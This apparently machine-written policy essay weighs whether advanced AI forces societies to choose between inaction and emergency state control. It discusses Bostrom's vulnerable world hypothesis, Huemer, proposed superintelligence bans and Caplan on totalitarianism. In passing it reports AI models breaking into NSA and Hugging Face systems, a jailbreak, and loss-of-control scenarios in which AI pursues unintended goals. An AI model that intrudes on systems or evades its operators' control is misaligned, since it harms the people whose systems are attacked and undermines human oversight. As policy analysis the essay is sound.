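# Security or freedom: whether advanced AI forces a choice between inaction and emergency control

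## The claim that society must choose between security and freedom

The security-or-freedom dilemma is the claim that governments can respond to advanced artificial intelligence in only two ways. Under *inaction*, they add no binding public rules on advanced AI beyond the general law, and sooner or later someone uses these systems for mass harm or loses control of them. Under *emergency control*, they quickly use exceptional powers over AI, such as shutdown orders, seizure or mass monitoring, with reduced checks. According to the claim, people lose their security under inaction, starting with the security of their computers and networks, and lose their freedom under emergency control. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, popularized a version of the dilemma in his book *The Coming Wave* (2023). An essay in the British magazine New Humanist sums up the hope of escaping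 it as "no catastrophe, no tyranny".

### How the question became political in 2026

The dispute is about *frontier models*, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. In late 2026 such a model can take a goal, write and run software to reach it, and correct its own errors for hours without human help. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tests publicly available models on skills that matter for AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these skills are growing fast and getting harder to measure. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's newest model solved two open problems in black hole physics before release and, in 30 hours, turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Anthropic sells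 the model in two versions. Fable is available to everyone and has safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Gangwar (2026) explains in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that Mythos lacks those safeguards; only authorised organisations can use it.

AI also speeds up the building of AI. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its central estimate is that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. But Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold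 for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed that threshold. Legislatures don't speed up to match, which is a large part of why people discuss emergency powers.

Politics moved quickly too. In April 2026 the heads of US banks met urgently with the Treasury Secretary and the chairman of the central bank because an earlier Mythos model could find and exploit software flaws, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). That same month, an opinion piece in The Progressive (2026) complained that nobody had proposed a law for handling an AI crisis. By autumn, Congress had several AI shutdown bills before it. In between, AI agents under test at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a researcher named Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a public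 warning about human extinction. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) describes how a run of outages in email, air travel and banking then added to the fear of AI, although the Director of National Intelligence had concluded that they were not a cyberattack. Giella also quotes a poll in which 81% of voters wanted candidates who support AI safety, but an AI safety advocacy group ran the poll, so the figure may be too high. After the midterm elections, the governor of California asked for a state power to shut down AI agents in an emergency, as Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) reports.

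By then the United States had already tried something close to emergency control. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. This was apparently the first time that Washington forced a commercial AI product offline (Stan, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). The legal basis was export control, which governs what may leave the country. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no specific reasons. The company believed that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards, and said that a demonstration of it had revealed only a few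 minor flaws, all already known. Anthropic is an interested party, but the speed of the order, the lack of specific reasons and the use of export law are what people on both sides of the dilemma have in mind when they talk about emergency control.

### The argument in four premises

Stated loosely, the dilemma is hard to test. It gets easier as an argument with numbered premises:

1. Advanced AI will give many actors, or AI systems themselves, the means to do catastrophic damage.
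2. Without state action, that damage will come.
3. Only emergency control can prevent it.
4. Emergency control destroys freedom.

Therefore society must lose its security or its freedom.

The argument is valid, so its conclusion is true if its premises are. Premises 1 to 3 together amount to the claim that society loses its security if the state does not use emergency control. Premise 4 is that society loses its freedom if the state does use it. The state must either use emergency control or not, so society loses at least one of the two. It could lose both, because premise 3 makes emergency control necessary for safety but nothing in the argument makes it sufficient, so a government could take the powers and still fail to stop the disaster.

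The conclusion no longer follows if any one premise is false. Premise 1 fails if AI helps defenders as much as attackers, because attackers would then have better tools but still be unable to do catastrophic damage. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI and Harvard, estimates that in computer security AI will end up helping defenders more than attackers, possibly after a bad period early on. Giella quotes Bill Gates as saying that AI systems acting by themselves do not yet "autonomously grab computers" in a way that nobody can shut down. The later question of how far better defences can replace control tests this premise.

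Most worried experts would not accept the word "will" in premise 2. The New Humanist essay collects their estimates. In a 2023 survey of AI experts, the median estimate was a 5% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment within a hundred years if someone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, put the risk of extinction within 30 years at 10% without strong regulation, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the risk of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, does accept the premise as written, because he thinks that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. If the risk is 10%, a society that does nothing has a 90% chance of keeping both its security and its freedom. Whether anyone should take a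 gamble with those stakes is a question about precaution. The survey and Hinton's figure cover only the very worst outcomes, though. An attack that takes down a country's hospitals or power grid for weeks is presumably a good deal more likely.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. That premise is false if *limited standing rules* would be enough, meaning ordinary law made in advance that binds a narrow set of AI developers or uses and that courts can review. It can be tested by asking what the laws and proposals between inaction and emergency control could stop. The premise could also be false today and true in a few years. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI at all. Powerful hardware spreads, better algorithms reduce the computing power that a dangerous model needs, and nobody can recall a catastrophically dangerous model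 once its developer has released it. Nor can anyone be sure of noticing the point of no return. Barnett recommends fairly inexpensive steps now that keep restraint possible later. If this is right, inaction can make premise 3 true.

Premise 4 depends on how long emergency control lasts and how far it reaches. A shutdown order against one company and permanent monitoring of every computer are both emergency control, but they would affect freedom very differently. Legal scholars writing in Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, defend a test that courts could apply to emergency measures in stable democracies, where judges actively review such measures and *sunset clauses* end them on a set date unless the legislature renews them. Under those conditions, emergency control might restrict some freedom for some months. Their critics see an opening for autocratic decrees.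 In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2026) warns that fear of AI may make officials used to invoking emergency powers before any actual emergency. Two later questions bear on the premise: whether emergency powers stay temporary, and how much monitoring the control of AI would need.

### Forced choice and trade-off

Premises 3 and 4 assume that society faces a *forced choice* between security and freedom rather than a *trade-off*. In a trade-off, getting more of one good means giving up some of another, and many mixtures are possible. For example, a lower speed limit on a road past a school saves lives but slows drivers, and the town can choose 30 miles an hour, 20, or 20 during school hours only. The town would face a forced choice if it had exactly two options, such as closing the road or abolishing the limit, and each gave up something vital.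 The town can also build a raised crossing, which saves lives and delays drivers by only a few seconds. It would still have to trade safety against speed, but it could get more safety for the same delay.

Few people deny that security and freedom sometimes trade off in AI policy. Barak describes an axis from "control" (keep the best models to governments and trusted parties, restrict information about AI research) to "distribution" (spread access widely, make labs and governments more transparent). Moves toward control reduce some risks and raise others, above all the concentration of power. Barak doubts that either extreme ends well and wants restrictions that target specific, measurable risks. This treats the tradeoff as a matter of degree, like setting a speed limit. Defenders of the dilemma have to show something much stronger, that every policy between the extremes is either unavailable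 or useless.

American debate has sometimes sounded as if society obviously had to choose between security and freedom. In *The End of the AI Binary*, Frazier (2026) recalls a contest between "accelerationists", who wanted to spread even very capable models fast, and "doomers", who demanded extensive testing before release. He considers the collapse of that binary overdue. But a duty to test a model before release is a limited standing rule, so even this polarised debate was partly about an option between inaction and emergency control.

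### Four threats under the word "security"

The most immediate threat is intrusion into computer systems. *Digital security* is the protection of computers, networks, data and services against intrusion and sabotage, and attackers have already used AI against it. Small Wars Journal reports that in September 2025 Anthropic found a Chinese state-sponsored group using its model Claude to attack technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. This was possibly the first large cyberattack carried out mostly without human involvement. Defence is also most promising in this area, because owners can use the same models as attackers to find flaws in their systems.

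Barak is less sure that defence has the advantage against weapons made with AI help than he is about computer security. He points out that anyone who wants a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon needs materials and manufacturing as well as knowledge, and has to obtain them without being noticed. Biological weapons worry him most, because a lack of knowledge may be the main obstacle to making them.

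Another risk is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals that its operators did not intend and they cannot stop or correct it. Vetting customers does not help here, because the danger may come from the developer's own system. Barak thinks current models fail in "bounded" ways, by misreading an instruction or cutting corners, and do not secretly pursue long-term goals of their own. He grants that this could change as they grow more capable.

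The last threat is attack by another state, or domination by one that has pulled ahead. Premise 3 looks weakest here. A government's emergency powers stop at its border, and a country that shuts down its own best models may be easier to attack. Daniel Trusilo, a political scientist and former soldier, argues in *AI at the nexus of security and freedom* (2026) that no army can responsibly give up tools that its opponents will use. Trusilo adds that a state that drops its principles to defend itself has undermined its reason for doing so.

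Some lists of security threats also include tyranny. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, covers both the loss of control to a rogue superintelligence and "global tyranny" under a single actor who controls AI. Tyranny is usually what people fear from too much security policy. If it is also a security threat, then the two sides of the dilemma overlap.

### Four meanings of "freedom"

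Freedom in the plainest sense means that nobody stops people from doing what they want to do. The June order interfered with this freedom for every customer who was using Fable 5 that afternoon. Privacy is a separate freedom, the ability to keep one's messages, movements and associations from being watched. The order did not affect it, but mass monitoring would. Privacy is also at risk under inaction. The journalist James Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, argues that the technology for observing people on an industrial scale already exists and is widely used, and points out that US agencies can legally buy the data that links an anonymous account to a name.

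Freedom of speech and research is at stake when a government restricts what scientists may publish about AI or forbids the release of an *open-weight model*, a model whose trained parameters anyone can download and, with enough hardware, run or alter. Such a rule might heavily burden a few thousand researchers while leaving most citizens' lives unchanged.

The remaining meaning is freedom from arbitrary power, which the philosopher Philip Pettit calls non-domination. A slave whose kind master rarely interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time and for any reason. In Pettit's view, a law can interfere with people without dominating them, as long as they can contest it and hold its makers to account. By this standard, the June order is troubling mainly because a letter without specific reasons was enough to take two products offline. An earlier clash fits the same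 pattern. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, on 27 February 2026 the US president and defence secretary declared Anthropic a threat to the national supply chain and barred it from government contracts, because it would not let the government use its model for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons beyond human control.

Arbitrary power can also grow when the state does not act. Barak counts a future under "a small group of unelected humans" among the bad outcomes even if everyone in it is well off, and such a group could come from the AI companies. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a study of surveillance and predictive-policing systems, treats authoritarianism as a set of practices that occur under very different kinds of government, and finds that decentralization can let such systems escape oversight. Premise 4 is therefore strongest when "freedom" means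 privacy and emergency control means mass monitoring. It is much weaker when emergency control means a brief shutdown order approved by a judge, and inaction does not guarantee non-domination either.

### Four positions

Most views on the dilemma fall into four groups. Defenders of strong control argue that only exceptional state power, backed by equally extensive monitoring, can stop a single reckless or hostile actor from causing an irreversible disaster. Their opponents argue that this power is the greater danger, since a government can use it against anyone and may never give it up. Advocates of a middle path hold that narrow rules, passed early and open to challenge in court, can prevent most of the harm and make an emergency less likely. Others deny that society must choose between security and freedom, arguing that secure systems protect privacy and speech, while open criticism finds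 the flaws that make systems insecure.

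## The case that only strong control can prevent disaster

The best-known argument that only extraordinary state power can prevent disaster comes from *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks how a civilisation could survive an invention that let almost anybody destroy a city. He mentions AI mostly in passing, but readers are tempted to treat the paper mainly as an argument about superintelligence, as Nielsen (2023) remarks in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, partly because Bostrom is well known for earlier work on that subject.

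### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity can't put a ball back, because nobody can un-invent a technology. Bostrom thinks that only luck has kept us from drawing a black ball.

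His main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce, but nobody knew this when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough, Szilard could have kept quiet, but other physicists would have made the same discovery. A government could have closed every physics department, and the secret would still have leaked. After the first cities were destroyed, the government might have tried to confiscate all glass and batteries, using informants and police raids, but some people would have hidden theirs.

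The hypothesis generalises this story. If technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation moves far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means an event at least as bad as 15% of the world's population dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. The default condition is roughly the world as it is now. States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly condemn. No world institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. And motives vary so widely that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great harm to themselves.

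Bostrom sorts the possible disasters by who causes the damage and why:

- Type 1 ("easy nukes"): Mass destruction becomes so easy that somebody in the apocalyptic residual will do it. Both the ease and the harm matter. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a germ that could kill billions, civilisation would probably last only a few years.
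- Type 2a ("safe first strike"): A few powerful actors can cause devastation and have strong reasons to do it. If either superpower could have wiped out the other's nuclear forces in one blow during the Cold War, mutual fear might have driven them into a war that neither wanted.
- Type 2b ("worse global warming"): Very many people each gain from doing something slightly harmful, and the harm adds up to devastation. Bostrom imagines a planet that warms by 15 or 20 degrees instead of 3.
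- Type 0 ("surprising strangelets"): A technology has a hidden danger that ordinary care doesn't reveal, such as a physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet.

Bostrom says in a note that a race to build superintelligence belongs under Type 2a. The leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone who will take bigger risks. Nobody in this scenario wants a catastrophe, so monitoring ordinary citizens would do little to prevent one.

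He then considers four remedies: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. Stopping all invention is unrealistic and would be a catastrophe, because it would mean permanent stagnation. Slowing particular dangerous lines of research and speeding up protective ones makes sense, but it mostly buys time. Changing motives could help if the danger came from a handful of powerful states, but it does little against Type 1 dangers, since a single remaining fanatic may be enough to cause disaster. That leaves policing, which could stop individuals, and global governance, which could stop states. Some dangers require both. If one engineered germ could kill billions, a single country that failed to police its territory would endanger all the others.

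Bostrom illustrates very intensive policing with a "high-tech panopticon", named after a prison designed so that a guard could watch any inmate at any time. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck that records sound and films in all directions. AI software interprets the recordings as they come in and passes anything suspicious to a human "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. If the price fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of world economic output, and Bostrom thinks savings on ordinary crime might cover it. The $140 figure is a supposition about future prices and includes only financial costs.

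### What Bostrom leaves open

Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. If it is true, a *general* ability to survive black balls would require much stronger policing and global governance. This gives societies a reason to build those powers, and the reason gets stronger as the hypothesis gets more probable. Bostrom expressly declines to say whether it outweighs the reasons against, several of which he lists himself, including the chance that surveillance would protect despots from rebellion and bring about lasting authoritarian rule. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, who replied in the same journal with *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, thinks that some critics have misread Bostrom as, roughly, proposing to hang a camera around every neck.

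In practice he would start with limited standing rules. Governments could track dangerous biological materials, run background checks on staff in certain laboratories and make suppliers verify their customers. He warns that these rules would protect against only some possible disasters, and perhaps only for a while.

Bostrom's point about timing is harder for a defender of freedom to dismiss. A panopticon would take many years to build, but a disaster could come with only hours or days of warning, so a government that waits for proof may act too late. Bostrom considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, and he admits that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests designs in which several independent parties must agree before the system can operate, and he speculates that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in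 a panic. His conclusion is conditional, but acting on it might mean giving up a good deal of freedom before anybody knows whether the condition holds.

Nielsen points out that the hypothesis covers all possible future technologies and isn't testable in the usual sense. He contrasts it with a rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which says that technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are. He sees a continuum between the two and has come to doubt the friendly end. He also asks whether someone could design surveillance that catches catastrophic plots while guaranteeing liberties as good as today's. He has no design to offer, but he notes that most surveillance systems were built with little outside oversight, so there should be room for improvement.

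### Huemer's case for watching everyone

Michael Huemer, a philosopher at the University of Colorado, reached a similar conclusion while looking for the strongest argument against libertarianism. Huemer's *The Case for Tyranny* (2020) begins with the value of the future. If humanity lasts another million years, with about 8 billion people alive at a time and each living for 80 years, some 100 trillion more people will be born. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction therefore means an expected loss of 100 million lives, though most people would dismiss a risk that small.

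The argument about technology is that advances tend to be more potent (they have bigger effects), more efficient (they take less money, time and skill) and "pervertable" (anyone can turn them to bad ends). Aeroplanes carry people across oceans, but terrorists have also flown them into buildings. If these trends continue far enough, a single person will be able to destroy everything cheaply and easily. Huemer thinks humanity would then be destroyed by the next day. The argument depends only on people being diverse, not on a dark view of human nature, because among 8 billion people someone will think that destroying everything is a good idea.

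Huemer thinks that tight, targeted restrictions on technologies that could kill millions have worked so far because there are so few such technologies, nuclear weapons above all. In future there may be many more, and nobody may be able to foresee all the ways in which someone could try to destroy the species. Defensive technology has the same problem, and Huemer also thinks that defence usually loses because destroying things is cheaper than protecting them. During the Cold War, according to the essay, the US defence secretary Robert McNamara told the Soviets that America would answer a missile shield by building more missiles. Building more missiles cost less than building a system that could shoot them down.

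Huemer's remaining option is to monitor everyone at all times, especially government officials, so that other people can step in when somebody starts to end the world. He isn't enthusiastic about it. He says he chose the title partly to attract clicks, and he ends the essay with a blank option (d) and asks somebody to fill it in. When readers objected that states have also caused terrible destruction, he agreed but replied that the danger from individuals remains. Another reader hoped for moral improvement. Huemer answered that evolution and culture have already made suicide and murder rare, but nowhere near rare enough if each of 8 billion people could kill everyone.

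I think his objection to targeted restrictions is weaker than it looks, because watching people has the same difficulty.

If nobody can foresee which technologies are dangerous, the people monitoring won't know which activities to interrupt either. They can at least react to the first strange experiment, while a legislature has to rewrite its list of restricted technologies. But as Bostrom notes, monitoring works only if the preparations are visible, last long enough to be interrupted, and look different from behaviour society wants to allow.

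Ćirković disputes the assumption that nobody can foresee the dangers. He wants researchers to map the space of possible technologies, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, so that they can find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He argues that the map need not be complete, since a good mechanic can repair a car without knowing every part, by understanding which groups of parts do what. Existing forecasting methods are far from producing such a map. Bostrom also mentions in a note that research into risks can itself produce dangerous information, and a detailed map of ways to end civilisation would help anyone who wanted to do so.

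### How limited access can do the work of surveillance

Simple arithmetic shows what restrictions and monitoring each contribute. Suppose a million people are able to do the damage, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year. Each person then has a 0.999999 chance of not trying, so the chance that nobody tries is 0.999999 raised to the power of one million, or about 0.37. The chance of at least one attempt that year is therefore about 63%.

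In general, with *n* people and a yearly chance *p* for each, the chance of at least one attempt is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A government can lower *n* by restricting access, or it can catch attempts before they succeed:

| People able to do the damage | Share of attempts stopped | Chance that at least one attempt gets through in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | none | about 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 99% | about 1% |
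| 1,000 | none | about 0.1% |

Cutting access from a million people to a thousand leaves about a tenth as much risk as a police force that stops 99 attempts out of 100, and it leaves the other 999,000 people unwatched. The difference grows over time. If the yearly risk is 1% with the police force and 0.1% with restricted access, the risk over fifty years is about 39% with the first and 5% with the second.

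The numbers are invented, and real people don't act independently, since one attack can inspire others. But the lesson doesn't depend on the exact figures. Limiting access can serve the same purpose as surveillance, and it may not take much state power. In a comment on Huemer's essay, a reader named Matthew Skene suggested making the producers and distributors of dangerous materials heavily liable for misuse, so that they would check their customers to protect themselves.

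Access limits fail when the ingredients are already everywhere, like the glass and batteries in Bostrom's story. They also fail when the danger is information that others can copy or rediscover. For example, after an open-weight model is released, the developer can no longer choose who runs it. And access limits don't help much when the few people who keep access are the danger. A thousand vetted engineers racing a rival company may build something they can't control, even if none of them wants to hurt anyone.

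If access limits fail completely, policing would have to be almost perfect. Suppose all 8 billion people could do the damage and each had a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year. There would be about 8,000 attempts a year, and stopping 99% of them would leave 80. To get the yearly risk down to 1%, the police would have to stop all but about one attempt in 800,000, which is why Bostrom writes of "extremely effective" policing and arrives at cameras on everyone.

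### The case for prohibiting superintelligence

People who want governments to ban superintelligence apply this reasoning to a technology that only a few companies could currently build. Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that a nuclear weapon is a tool that humans decide whether to use, whereas a superintelligent system would pursue its own objectives and could overpower any country's security forces. Developers don't know how to prevent this, because they grow AI systems out of enormous amounts of data and understand little of what happens inside them (Miotti cites an estimate of 3% from Anthropic's Dario Amodei). Even if one laboratory solved the problem, nothing would stop another laboratory or country from rushing ahead without the solution.

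By June 2026, the United States had introduced voluntary pre-release reviews and export controls, which Miotti considers far too weak. The article quotes General Joshua Rudd, head of the National Security Agency, as confirming that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. Miotti sees this as a sign of what is coming, but not as the main danger.

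Under the proposed treaty, each member country would stop anyone from building superintelligence on its territory. Members would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against outsiders who tried. Miotti thinks they could enforce this because so few companies control the supply of advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced ones, the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that make them, and the American company Nvidia dominates their design. The data centres also use as much power as small cities and show up on satellite images. Like Barnett, Miotti warns that this advantage may not last, because within a few years the necessary hardware could shrink so much that monitoring becomes impossible and even terrorists could build such systems. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Miotti urges governments not to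 wait for another warning shot.

An earlier paper, Miotti's *Taking control*, written for Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, goes into more detail. An international body would set two limits on the compute used to train a model. Only the body's own secure laboratory could develop AI above the higher limit, which Miotti proposed setting at 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about the compute used to train the ChatGPT of the time. Between the two limits, a company would first have to prove to a regulator that its system was safe. Below the lower limit, nothing would change. Governments would also maintain a "kill switch", meaning the staff and procedures to detect a dangerous system, raise the alarm and quickly halt its training or withdraw it from use. They would hold regular drills, such as taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

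Neither text accepts that a ban would take away people's freedom in general. The treaty article doesn't discuss the question. *Taking control* comes closer, saying that the vast majority of AI work could continue unhindered. Miotti expects governments to be able to monitor the hardware for training advanced AI without needlessly burdening ordinary people, because it differs from what consumers buy. Miotti accepts something like premise 3, that only strong control can prevent disaster, but gives no support to premise 4, that such control destroys freedom.

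This is plausible for privacy, because inspecting a few hundred buildings is far less intrusive than putting a camera around every neck. But the plan still has drawbacks. A limit at the level of the 2023 ChatGPT would presumably rule out new models as capable as the ones people use every day in 2026. The paper also concedes that experts don't know how to prove that a powerful system is safe, so the middle tier, though formally open, might be closed in practice too. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute goes further in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), proposing to ban large-scale training and restrict research as well. Restricting research directly limits scientific freedom, and Scher acknowledges that inspectors would find it hard to tell harmless AI work from the dangerous kind. The institute's fuller proposal, *An International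 Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, aims to stop *premature* development, so it doesn't present the ban as necessarily permanent. Another text in favour of a ban, *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, says it would need monitoring and strict enforcement. The discussion of monitoring takes up what inspectors would have to watch.

A ban would thus be much less drastic if it came early. While a dangerous model needs a vast data centre, a ban would severely restrict only a handful of companies, and legislatures could pass it in advance as ordinary law. If such a model could run on common hardware, governments would have to search homes and offices to enforce the same ban, as in Bostrom's scenario of confiscated batteries. Miotti's warning about shrinking hardware therefore gives even someone who cares mostly about freedom a reason to support acting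 early.

Bills in the United States and Britain would ban superintelligence, Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. More than 70 British MPs asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back Alex Sobel's bill, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026).

### Whether enough people want mass destruction

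Many people's first reaction to Bostrom and Huemer is that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, and that those who do tend to lack the skill. History so far supports this view, since no terrorist group is known to have had a nuclear weapon. The one-in-a-million figure is a guess. If the true figure were one in a billion, a million capable people would produce a yearly risk of only 0.1%, and even then an attempt could fail.

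Bostrom replies that some people clearly do want to cause mass destruction, since both al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to get nuclear and biological weapons. He also argues that their rarity helps less than one would expect. Nobody knows whether a future weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, so devastating civilisation might take thousands of fanatics or just one. Halving the number of fanatics would therefore matter only in the few cases where their number was close to the number needed. Bostrom guesses that it would remove 5 or 10% of the Type 1 risk. By the arithmetic above, even if each of 8 billion capable people had only a one-in-a-billion chance per year of trying, there would still be about eight attempts annually.

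So the objection is strong only while few people have the means. It is weaker still for digital security, because someone who breaks into a hospital's computers usually wants money, which is a common motive. Bostrom observes that extortion, ideology and curiosity already motivate hackers, though he thinks far fewer people would use a nuclear bomb than would break into a network. The objection doesn't apply to the case for banning superintelligence, because developers in a hurry could lose control of it without anyone having bad intentions.

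### Whether oppression creates new attackers

A different problem, Ćirković suggests, is that totalitarianism is an important reason people join the apocalyptic residual, which Bostrom treats as a more or less fixed part of humanity. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye, a young Chinese astrophysicist, sees Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution. She comes to despise humankind and later invites an alien civilisation to invade the Earth.

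If real people react this way, strong control could increase the danger it is meant to prevent. More surveillance would bring a society closer to totalitarian rule, the oppression would radicalise more people, and the government would respond to the larger threat with still more surveillance. Ćirković recommends limiting totalitarian movements and winning back people who have turned to extremism. He presents these measures as an addition to Bostrom's remedies, and he grants that something like the panopticon could still be necessary if humanity is unlucky.

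The evidence is thin. Ćirković cites scholars who describe a morbid streak in totalitarian movements, but his main illustration is a novel, and he gives no figures for how many people oppression radicalises or how many of them would want to destroy civilisation rather than their own government. Whether surveillance reduces the risk overall depends on the size of this effect and on the share of attempts it stops. In the example with a million capable people, surveillance that stops 99% of attempts cuts the yearly risk from 63% to 1%. If oppression made people ten times as likely to try, the risk would rise to about 10%, still far lower than without surveillance. Only a hundredfold increase would cancel the benefit. But a system that stopped only half of all attempts would increase the risk if it more than doubled the number of people who tried.

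## The case that strong control is the greater danger

Many of the people who most fear government control of AI also accept that AI is dangerous. They argue that a country can rebuild after most disasters but may never get rid of a government strong enough to prevent them all. Most of their arguments apply only to power that nobody can check, and not to a narrow law that courts can review. But two of them, about licensing and the pace of invention, apply to almost any rule on how companies develop AI.

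### Why totalitarian regimes have fallen so far

In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) examines governments that tried to remake human nature by terror, above all the Soviet Union, Nazi Germany and Maoist China. Such governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. The main ones didn't last very long, and Caplan asks whether that was inevitable or lucky.

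He thinks these regimes ended mostly by luck. Only military defeat removed the Nazis, and Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. New leaders, rather than economic failure, changed the communist regimes, whose rule was very secure while millions starved and which began to reform when conditions were comparatively good. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping moved China towards a market economy, and Gorbachev's moderate reforms got out of hand.

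The new leaders had lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can shut out the rest of the world, as North Korea does, but then it stops borrowing ideas and may fall so far behind that foreigners can remove it at little risk. A totalitarian *world* government would avoid both problems, because its officials would have no better-off neighbours to envy and it could stagnate for centuries without a rival overtaking it.

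Caplan doesn't think better surveillance would make such regimes last longer. After Stalin, the Soviet Union kept its people afraid by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. Caplan thinks the main threat to a regime is a secret sceptic who rises to the top of the party. He therefore worries about brain scans or genetic tests that could screen sceptics out, and about life extension, which could keep a dictator in office indefinitely.

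Caplan puts the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand at 5%. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. He admits these are guesses, but they are useful for weighing a policy. Taken at face value, they imply that a treaty that made a single world government four percentage points more likely would add about one point to the risk of lasting totalitarianism. The treaty would be worth having if it cut the risk of an equally bad AI disaster by more than one point. Caplan suggests that endless totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, in which case the treaty would have to reduce the risk of extinction from AI by more to be worthwhile. But a treaty that left every country independent would add very little risk of totalitarianism.

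Caplan also concedes that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity really is doomed without decisive action. But he doubts most claims of doom, because history has shown that "moderation and inaction are underrated". Totalitarian governments are also bad at noticing disasters, since people are afraid to report bad news. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. So a government that takes total control for the sake of security might end up less secure, although Caplan grants that such governments can be very effective against dangers they take seriously.

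In a post on Econlib (2008), Caplan admitted that he had never lain awake worrying that campaigns against climate change or asteroid strikes would lead to totalitarian rule. A reader pointed out that the people watching for asteroids wanted only a few tens of millions of dollars for telescopes, computers and camera chips. That is a fair reply, since taking a catastrophe seriously doesn't commit anyone to world government. Another reader, commenting on an earlier Econlib post (2005), said that disorder can also lead people to give up their freedom, citing the chaos in Germany before the Nazis took power. If that's right, a government that does nothing about a real danger may make it more likely that a worse one replaces it.

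### What changes when rulers no longer need people

Even the worst dictators have needed soldiers to fire on crowds, officials to carry out orders and informers to report their neighbours, and any of these people may refuse. In August 1991, hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI systems and robots did this work, a ruler would have far fewer people to persuade.

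This addresses a dictator's problems more directly than anything on Caplan's list. A ruler who governs through machines needs no large party, so there are fewer sceptics to screen out. An AI system that keeps enforcing a dead founder's wishes could also reduce the problem of succession. The regime would still be in danger from the outside world unless AI also gave it a decisive military lead.

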